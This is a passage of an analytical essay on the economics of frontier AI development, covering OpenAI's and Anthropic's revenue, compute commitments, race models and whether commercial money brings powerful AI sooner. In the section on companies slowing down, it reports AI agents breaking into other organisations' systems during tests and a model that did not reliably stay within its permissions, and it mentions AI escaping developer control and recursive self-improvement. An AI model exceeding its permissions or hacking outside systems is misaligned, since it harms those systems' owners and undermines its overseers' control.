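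OpenAI depends much more on investors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* cites one unnamed person for the revenue figure. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter, also from one unnamed source. If both figures are right, sales covered 48% of costs. OpenAI had recently received $11 billion, the first part of a new funding round, which is about enough to cover one such quarterly loss. The loss only approximates the cash OpenAI used, because it can include pay in shares and leave out spending on buildings and chips.

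Fast-growing companies often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A firm that earns $4 billion in October has a run rate of $48 billion, even if it earned much less in earlier months. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate had stayed at about $50 billion for two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. An unnamed source had told Reuters in October that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. The research firm Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that company's run rate at $80 billion at the end of October, up from $65 billion in July.

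The two companies have calculated revenue differently, so their figures aren't fully comparable. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses that bought Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keep a fee on each sale. Anthropic counts fees to partners as costs, so its revenue seems to include money it never receives.

### Who pays for the computers

Sales can pay for computers already in use, but new data centres need funding before their customers arrive. Most of that funding comes from large technology companies. After first-quarter earnings, Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips) in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, as Fortune reported in July, and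 Alphabet raised its to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE.

OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined revenue run rate of about $130 billion, less than a fifth of the $725 billion. Their sales clearly couldn't pay for all this construction, though the four companies also build for other cloud customers and for their own products. Much of the money comes from advertising, online shopping and business software, which gives some support to Tyler's high ranking of search firms. Google builds its own frontier models, has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and rents it computers. Existing profits may not be enough for every company. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares.

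Companies' share of AI computing capacity has grown along with their spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 onwards. The private share of their total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and secret government machines would be especially hard to count. Private companies have since built larger sites. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's xAI, first among operational AI data centres, at about 946 megawatts.

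Anthropic rents most of its computers and has promised to rent many more. By November 2026, its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Sales pay for Anthropic's current operations, but these contracts make sense only if sales grow enormously.

Several of the companies Anthropic will pay are also its investors. When Anthropic listed, it sold $81 billion of shares to the public. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) describes a separate $26 billion sale to seven cloud and chip companies, including $10 billion each to Google and Nvidia. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud.

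An investment of this kind can partly pay for itself. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chip maker's products, and those cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker gets $6 billion back as profit, so its net cost for the shares is $4 billion. It can therefore accept a valuation that would be too high for an investor with nothing to sell. The developer still has to find real customers eventually, or the shares will be worth little and the orders will stop.

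Lenders also pay for chips. A company created for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chip maker Broadcom guarantees much of the debt. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom might have to cover the lenders' losses. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the first of these deals raised $35 billion and that Broadcom announced another, worth $63 billion, in October. Anthropic can also borrow up to $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google through convertible notes.

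### If investors lose confidence

Investors became more cautious in the autumn of 2026, but they still gave Anthropic the money it wanted. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October. After a sharp fall in technology shares on 5 November, some were considering a valuation of $1.1 trillion. Two weeks later Anthropic sold shares for $83 each, above the range it had first proposed, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

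A deeper loss of confidence would affect the two developers differently. If OpenAI could raise no more money and used up its reserves, it would have to cut its costs by about half to match its third-quarter sales. The cuts would probably include research, because cutting service to customers would also reduce sales. Anthropic's sales roughly cover its current costs, and it has a large cash reserve. Its main risk is that it has committed to buy computing years ahead, while its customers have made no matching commitment.

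IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report, based on an earlier draft of the prospectus, that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. About 80% of this either couldn't be cancelled or would be owed even if Anthropic didn't use the computers. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) note in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that many customers, by contrast, can cut their spending at any time. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that Meta and Microsoft, both huge customers, have been pushing their staff towards in-house tools.

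Suppose a developer with revenue of $70 billion a year expects five times as much next year and reserves $200 billion of computing to serve the demand. If revenue only doubles, to $140 billion, it will owe $60 billion more than it takes in, before paying its staff. Amodei described this risk on a podcast in early 2026, saying that if revenue grew fivefold a year when he had planned for tenfold, "then you go bankrupt".

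Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recover the money it has committed. Its quarterly revenue growth has already slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Even 47% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year, so the commitments may be affordable. But if demand for coding tools were close to saturation, growth could slow much further.

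Anthropic can end some contracts early. It has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month until 2029 to use Nvidia chips, but from early 2027 it can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Doing so would save money but leave Anthropic with fewer chips for training and for serving customers.

Data centres would survive a crash in share prices. Firms with large profits from other businesses could rent any left empty cheaply and hire the researchers. So a crash might well shift the lead from specialised developers to a company such as Google, although it would also slow the construction of new data centres.

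### What customers are buying

Coding seems to account for much of the growth in sales. Anthropic's revenue rose from $376 million in the first quarter of 2025, when it released its programming tool Claude Code, to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest cause of this growth, and says its annualized revenue passed $2.5 billion in February 2026. Anthropic's total annualized revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about $19 billion, so Claude Code provided around 13%. Coding's share was probably higher, because programmers also use Claude through other companies' tools.

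Spending per user also suggests that coding matters a great deal. Business customers spend an average of less than $75 a month for each person who uses Claude for work other than coding, according to Rijo (2026), *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. At that rate, a customer would need more than 11,000 such users to spend $10 million a year, yet about 250 customers spend at least that much. Many of them must be paying heavily for programming, or for automated work that isn't tied to individual users.

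OpenAI has a larger consumer business. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, and the company has started to sell advertising in ChatGPT. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that business customers provided more than half of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, partly because of coding tools. OpenAI has published no accounts to check this against.

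Trading and tax are small by comparison. OpenAI has a version of ChatGPT for investment banks and equity researchers that helps them produce financial models, research notes and presentations. The bank pays a fee for the software and keeps whatever it earns from acting on the research.

Tyler had expected programming tools to be hard to sell, which would have forced developers to choose between making money and getting machines to design machines. The tools he knew probably handled too few real tasks to save much labour. Current models can work on ordinary programs from plain English instructions, and programmers' time is expensive. Programmers can also run the code to see whether it works, so some of the checking is easier than it is for a legal memo or a consultant's report. Office AI would be much more valuable if its work were easier to review, and software is further along in this respect.

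When a developer improves its coding model to win customers, it also gets a better tool for building the next model. That tool speeds up research a lot if researchers are mostly waiting for code to be written, but much less if they are mostly waiting for available chips or don't know which experiment to try.

### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. From July through September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that since April, Anthropic staff's monthly Claude usage has been worth more at customer prices than their monthly pay, excluding shares.

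All of these figures come from Anthropic's internal records, which nobody outside the company has verified. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the company doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a single line or a whole set of changes. The company also doesn't disclose how much of the code people had to correct. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so the figures help to advertise it.

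Even if the figures are accurate, 45 times as much code doesn't mean 45 times as much progress. In the study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, coding activity rose far more than software releases did. Anthropic's own use of Claude would also look smaller if the company valued it at cost rather than at customers' prices, which include a margin. But when computing is scarce, chips that run Claude for Anthropic's staff can't serve customers, so the company gives up sales. It would be unlikely to do that unless its managers thought the benefit was large.

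Anthropic tried to measure research more directly in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had done. If the models overrate their own contribution, the true share is lower.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". By this, the company meant a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

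An outside test found a similar limit. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much about AI research in general, though they do suggest that AI was much better at building and running an experiment than at judging what the results were worth.

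Anthropic nevertheless expects a great deal from this work. It uses each Claude model to help build the next, which it calls "closing the loop", and Mowshowitz reads this as the company's core business plan. Anthropic says the process has led to advances that let it train and run models with less computing. It also warned investors that AI might soon accelerate progress dramatically by the company's own definition, which would trigger extra safety rules. A company selling shares has reason to promise rapid progress, although investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus.

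### Founders with other aims

The founders of the leading developers mostly didn't set out to sell programming tools. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the aim of "solving intelligence", and Google bought it in 2014, before it had a major commercial product. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose founders wanted to benefit humanity without having to produce a financial return. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with an emphasis on safety, and raised $124 million that year, about two years before they released Claude. Liang, too, put curiosity ahead of profit in explaining High-Flyer's early spending on AI.

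These cases count against a simple version of the commercial argument, in which a company sees a profitable use for AI and then develops it. The founders may have privately hoped to get rich, but they had easier ways to do that than a research project with no product.

OpenAI says it received only about $130 million in donations. It expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, so in 2019 it created a subsidiary that could offer investors a limited profit. Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter of 2026 were about $190 million a day, so those donations would have covered about 16 hours.

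Some early investors may have shared the founders' aims, but the public investors who bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares presumably wanted a return. The expectation of profit therefore explains how these developers could grow so large, though not why their founders started them. The money it attracts gives companies the means to build powerful AI first. It's unclear whether the same founders could have raised as much from governments or philanthropists, but OpenAI's experience with donations suggests that philanthropists would have been unlikely to give enough.

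Anthropic has tried to keep its investors' aims from replacing its own. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally choose a majority of the directors, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. The founders have promised to give 80% of their shares to charity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, so each would keep about $4 billion.

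These arrangements may make a difference when safety conflicts with sales. The Indian Express reports, for example, that Anthropic delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns. But its computing contracts limit how often it can do this, because even founders who cared nothing for profit would need enormous sales to pay some $895 billion for computing.

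## Does commercial competition bring powerful AI sooner?

Investors made OpenAI and Anthropic far larger than donations could have. Whether that money brought powerful AI closer depends on how fast AI would have advanced in a world where research grants and defence contracts still paid for it but nobody could sell it to a mass market. Any estimate of the difference is partly guesswork, because nobody can observe that world.

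Computing capacity gives a rough idea of how much companies speed up AI development. On Pilz and colleagues' figures, the share of AI supercomputer performance outside companies fell from 60% in 2019 to 20% in 2025. If total performance doubled every nine months over those six years, it grew 256-fold, while capacity outside companies grew about 85-fold, doubling roughly every eleven months. At that rate, without any companies in the field, capacity would have reached the actual 2025 total a little over two years later.

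The real delay could be shorter, because governments might have bought more chips if companies had bought fewer, especially for the military reasons that Shulman and Armstrong described. It could also be longer, because large sales to companies and consumers let makers afford to develop the chips that public laboratories used, and some governments probably invested only after commercial AI had shown what the chips could do.

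### What changed after ChatGPT

Companies were already investing in AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) cites figures showing that worldwide investment in AI start-ups rose from $1.7 billion in 2013 to $15.4 billion in 2017. Anthropic alone has since raised about nine times the 2017 total.

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that revenue growth at frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, accelerated from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. He argues that companies use revenue to buy compute, which keeps the growth going. Growth has since slowed at OpenAI and Anthropic.

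Rivals also began to overtake one another more often. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4's March 2023 score on this index remained the highest for almost a year. In 2025, six models set new records, four from OpenAI and two from Google, although some beat the previous record by less than the margin of error.

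To find out when the trend changed, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit put the change on 8 April 2024. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 points a year after it. The date is uncertain because only 17 models set records. When Epoch AI refitted the lines to random resamples of the data, 90% of the dates fell between March 2023 and August 2024, and the second line was usually between 1.3 and 3.1 times as steep as the first.

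A point on the index isn't a fixed amount of ability. The essay *General capability* compares it to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The size of the acceleration therefore depends partly on how Epoch AI builds the index. But Epoch AI also found an acceleration on a different kind of measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task can be, in a skilled person's working time, before a model fails half the time. Progress on this measure became about 40% faster in October 2024.

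### Money or method

The dates fit the commercial explanation fairly well. A developer who raised money in early 2023 still had to obtain chips and train a model, so the benefit might appear about a year later. But a new training method arrived in the same period. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its answer is correct.

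Reasoning models came out five months after Epoch AI's best estimate of when progress sped up, but they could still be the cause. A sudden jump in scores can make the estimated date too early, because two connected lines often fit best if the second starts to climb before the jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoided this problem by fitting unconnected lines to reasoning models and other models. On three of four measures, these lines predicted later results better than the alternatives did. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. But it covers only about a year before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

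Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The makers of non-reasoning models also had much more money after ChatGPT, so those models should have improved quickly too if money alone had caused the acceleration. This is good evidence that the method mattered, but it isn't conclusive, because developers probably put their best researchers and most of their chips into reasoning models.

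The effects of spending and of new training methods are also hard to separate. Companies developed reasoning models using reinforcement learning, which needs a lot of computing because a model has to make many attempts at each problem. The method works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and many customers pay for programming. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover these subjects, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

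A laboratory without outside investors was able to follow OpenAI quickly. DeepSeek, still funded by High-Flyer, released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after o1-preview. But DeepSeek already knew from OpenAI's example that the approach worked, and it might have taken far longer to find out by itself.

More recent evidence links sales to speed in another way. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It reported on 5 November 2026 that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR roughly estimated that the use of AI in research accounted for 80% of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its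 own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible.

If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the pace of research, it multiplies that pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. This supports Tyler's idea of a driving problem. Customers wanted programming tools, and those tools then sped up the research. Even without customers, Anthropic would have had reason to build the tools for its own staff, but it could hardly have paid for such large models.

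The doubling is open to doubt. METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9 times, but it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, according to the website Globaia. If Anthropic trailed its rivals in 2025, some of its acceleration was only catching up. METR also said the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Employees thought the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these informal answers very weak evidence. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful.

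Those redactions also show how competition can slow the field. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company withheld what was driving the acceleration partly because it was commercially sensitive and partly because it could help others go faster. Grant-funded researchers usually publish their methods, so a field without companies might have wasted less time rediscovering them. Commercial money very probably still sped up AI overall, because so much of the computing depended on it, but the change in the index in 2024 doesn't show how much was due to that money.

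### What a race does to care and spending

Competition may also speed up development by making developers less careful. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that competitive pressure may lead developers to take fewer precautions, which raises the risk of losing control of an AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically.

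In their model, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first. It succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

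Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, and all choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

s × e / μ = 1 / n, which gives s = μ / (e × n).

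If the result is above 1, every team takes full precautions. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose an s of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, s drops to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. If e is 0.5 instead, the risk is zero with two teams and 60% with five. Nobody knows the real values of μ and e, so these figures aren't forecasts.

The risk can be higher if the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader's safety then equals its lead over the second team divided by e, because if the leader took any more precautions, the second team would gain by cutting its own and overtaking. With two teams and the original values, the average lead is a third, so the risk rises from 50% to 67%. Real developers can learn much about one another's capabilities from public benchmarks.

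The model doesn't include time, so it can't show that a race makes AI arrive earlier. In the first example, all the teams skip the same amount of precautions, so none gains an advantage, but AI will still arrive sooner if skipping them saves time. Precautions can also save time, because an agent that escapes its developer's control may force the developer to stop work.

Naudé and Dimitri ask how much teams would spend on a race. In their model, a team that spends x while its rivals spend y builds AGI first with probability

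a × x / (b + x + y).

Here a is the highest chance of winning the team could have, and b represents the difficulty of the research. All teams pay their costs whether or not they win. Suppose the prize is $100 billion, a is 45%, b is $5 billion and no rival takes part. A team that wants the best chance of winning without losing money on average will spend $40 billion for a 40% chance. A team that wants the highest profit will spend only $10 billion for a 30% chance, because another $30 billion would raise its expected income by just $10 billion.

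In this model, the desire for profit leads to less investment than the desire to win. This weakens the simple claim that the profit motive brings powerful AI sooner. It also suggests why founders with other aims may have mattered so much, since they could spend investors' money more aggressively than an ordinary profit-seeking firm would. Investors who insisted on the highest profit would have capped their spending at $10 billion.

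A second prize increases spending. Suppose the team that wants to win also has a chance of up to 50% of ending up with a less powerful AI worth $20 billion. It will then spend $50 billion instead of $40 billion. Income from programming tools has the same effect, since a company can earn it without building powerful AI. But the extra $10 billion raises the chance of AGI only from 40% to 41%, because the team is already close to the 45% limit. More money brings powerful AI much sooner only if a shortage of money is holding back the research.

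Naudé and Dimitri find that only the most competitive team will invest if there is no second prize. But several companies are spending enormous sums, so presumably they either expect to earn something even if they come second or disagree about who is ahead.

### When companies slowed down

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

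OpenAI paused again in September after another incident. The Press Trust of India reported that this pause covered other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions.

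In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that developers across the industry should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, and that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom". Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises his three proposals: each company would give outside evaluators continuing access, developers in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian states. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, but President Trump rejected a slowdown.

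Anthropic had pledged in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the race in which capabilities are known, where the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) also quotes, second-hand, a passage in which Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mainly change who was in front.

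Anthropic doesn't seem to have slowed down in the weeks after Amodei's essay. METR's study continued until 29 October, and The Indian Express reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October. It may be unfair to expect an effect so soon, and Amodei had called for a joint slowdown. In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with principles for legislation and a list of voluntary steps by Anthropic. That month Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch index, according to Globaia.

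The pauses were short compared with the acceleration. A company that doubles its pace does two years' worth of work in one. It would lose about 4% of that work by stopping everything for two weeks, and would have to stop for half the year to cancel out the doubling. A longer pause could matter a great deal. Globaia reports that after METR's study, all six forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected an AI in 2027 that could match an AI company's best researchers and do all of the company's programming. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

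### Why the companies paused

Even a company that cares only about profit may want a short pause. Suppose a two-week pause would cost $500 million in sales, and a serious incident would cost $10 billion in damages and lost customers. The pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an incident by more than 5 percentage points. A six-month pause at the same rate would cost $6.5 billion, and would have to lower the chance by more than 65 points.

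The need to keep customers' trust is probably enough to explain the shelved release. Businesses give agents access to their files and accounts, so an agent that exceeds its permissions is a defective product, even to a developer that doesn't worry about catastrophe. Liability explains the training pauses better than trust does. Customers don't use a model while it is in training, but people whose systems it breaks into can sue the developer, even if the developer never sells the model.

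Fear of regulation may have contributed. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters in September that it was investigating AI companies, and Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its July incident. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that the Trump administration was encouraging companies to police themselves. Strict federal rules therefore didn't seem close. OpenAI also asked for mandatory national rules in September, which would be odd for a company that mainly wanted to avoid regulation, unless it expected the rules to burden its rivals more.

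Developers' safety aims are hard to separate from their commercial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. The leading company benefits if everyone slows down and the order stays the same. But warning that a product is dangerous could put investors off, and Anthropic did delay training a powerful model because of security concerns.

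How a company divides its computing would be better evidence than what its leaders write. Globaia reports that in one week of July, Anthropic used 6% of its research computing for safety. That figure is somewhat low because when work helped safety and capabilities equally, the company counted it as capabilities work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing, but Anthropic dropped that part of the study.

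Anthropic must follow extra safety rules once AI dramatically accelerates progress, and these rules may soon provide a clearer test. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed that threshold, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic stands. If the company agrees with Cotra, it will have to accept burdens that its rivals can avoid, while also answering to public shareholders.

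## Could a lone developer or a small team get there first?

A lone developer has little money for computing. They might still build powerful AI by discovering a method efficient enough to run without today's huge data centres, or by waiting until existing methods become cheap.

A small team can be well funded. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had about ten employees when Reuters reported in September 2024 that it had raised $1 billion. A team like that is better counted as a company. The lone-developer route covers people who can spend thousands of dollars, or at most a few million.

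### How few insights might be enough

Berglas thought that a few clever insights might solve AI quite suddenly, because the instructions for building a human brain are short. The human genome would fit on an audio CD, which holds about 700 megabytes, and only about 1.5% of the genome encodes genes. He guessed that 10% of that has to do with intelligence, and that about 1% of the intelligence-related part differs between people and chimpanzees. The difference then comes to about 0.01 megabytes. He reasoned that if such a small change turned an ape's intelligence into a person's, going from human to superhuman intelligence might not be much harder.

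However, a short program can be extremely hard to find. There are about 2^80,000 possible files of 0.01 megabytes, and the genome evolved through millions of years of selection among living animals. The genome also builds only a brain that can learn, and a child needs years of experience to become a capable adult. The size of the genome is therefore a poor guide to how much work the search or the training would take.

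Berglas also thought that hardware rarely held AI back. Desktop computers could already understand speech almost as well as people, and he estimated that this task takes up more than 0.01% of the brain. He reasoned that a machine ten thousand times faster should be about as powerful as a whole brain. But he didn't think a small team could make its own chips, which take large investments and many kinds of specialist, and he proposed a ban on faster chips for this reason. Even in his account, the programmers who finish the work depend on a large industry for their chips.

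*Foom & Doom 1* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) makes a stronger case for a sudden breakthrough. Byrnes believes that large language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that a different kind of AI, which learns more like the brain, will eventually replace them. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as more or less one learning algorithm. The same brain design has let people invent farming, computers and rockets, although evolution didn't prepare them for any of these.

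Byrnes guesses that an AI of this kind could reach human level on about one gaming graphics card, even counting its training. He thinks reaching superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of work once the approach began to look impressive. If he is right, tens of thousands of people and organisations could afford to train such an AI, and the commercial argument's fifth premise, that individuals can't pay for the compute and staff, would be false. Its third premise would also matter much less, because nobody would need the extra compute that income could buy.

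One objection is that somebody would already have found such a profitable idea. Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of profit at stake, but he gives examples of ideas that could have come years earlier, such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. Suitcases are a weak comparison, because presumably nobody was spending billions of dollars to improve them. By Byrnes's own account, researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand how the brain learns, so the idea, if it exists, is evidently hard to find.

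His case also depends on language models falling short of powerful AI, which he says he believes but doesn't argue for. If he is wrong, a company could build powerful AI by improving its existing models, before anyone finds a cheaper method.

### One leap or many parts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known advocate of the idea that a single team could make a sudden leap in AI. In his view, as the critical essay *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* summarises it, one team discovers the hidden keys to intelligence and builds a human-level AI. The AI then rewrites its own code, with each version better at making the next, and far surpasses everyone within days or even hours.

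Byrnes uses a formula of Bostrom's that helps to explain the disagreement:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. If both double, progress continues at the same speed. Yudkowsky expects optimisation power to rise sharply once the AI does the research itself. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once somebody has the right method, so he thinks progress would be very fast even if the AI never worked on improving itself.

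Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on this in 2008, replied that AI improves through many small innovations and a great deal of accumulated knowledge. In his view, no single discovery makes AI much easier to improve, and the effort is spread across an industry whose members copy and buy from one another. If a team had a thousandth of the capability of the rest of the industry and doubled it every month, it would need ten months to catch up even if the others made no progress. If its method leaked after three months, larger rivals could start doubling too.

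The history of language models mostly supports Hanson. Developers sold useful systems long before any was close to powerful AI, and DeepSeek followed OpenAI's first reasoning models within four months. But Hanson expected many firms to improve small parts of a larger system, and instead a few developers now each train a general model. Byrnes objects to using this history as a guide. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that the long series of improvements to language models comes from their reliance on data and compute, and wouldn't recur in an AI that learned like a brain.

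A sudden breakthrough might still benefit a company. If the remaining work took 30 person-years, a team of ten would need three years. A company with 300 suitable researchers would need about five weeks if it could divide the work perfectly, and perhaps a few months in practice. Byrnes expects the crucial research to come from people who experiment with small models and publish their papers and code online, where companies can read them.

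On the other hand, companies might not pay attention to the new approach in time. Byrnes expects it to attract little interest or money until it does something that language models can't, and by then it might be very close to superintelligence. A small team that needed little compute also wouldn't have to impress investors or release a product, so it could stay quiet about its work.

For illustration, suppose there is a 20% chance that one idea, inexpensive to carry out, is enough to build powerful AI, and that a quarter of the people able to find it work outside large organisations. There is then a 5% chance that an outsider finds it. An outsider is less likely than that to build powerful AI first, because a company may overtake them.

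### What a frontier model costs

Without such an idea, a small team has to pay for training by current methods. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They estimated that GPT-4's final run cost $40 million, including electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. Buying that hardware cost about $800 million. Renting avoids this upfront cost, but their estimates based on rental prices were on average about twice as high as those for owned hardware.

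If costs had kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Growth seems to have been a little slower. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. By then, the most expensive run had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, which means costs had doubled every year. At 2.4-fold growth, it would have cost about 18 times as much. Companies rarely publish their costs, so the most expensive run may be missing from the data.

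Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip, can in theory perform nearly 10^15 operations a second. At 35% of that speed, it would take about 46,000 years to train Grok 4. Renting enough chips to finish sooner would cost about $800 million at $2 per chip per hour.

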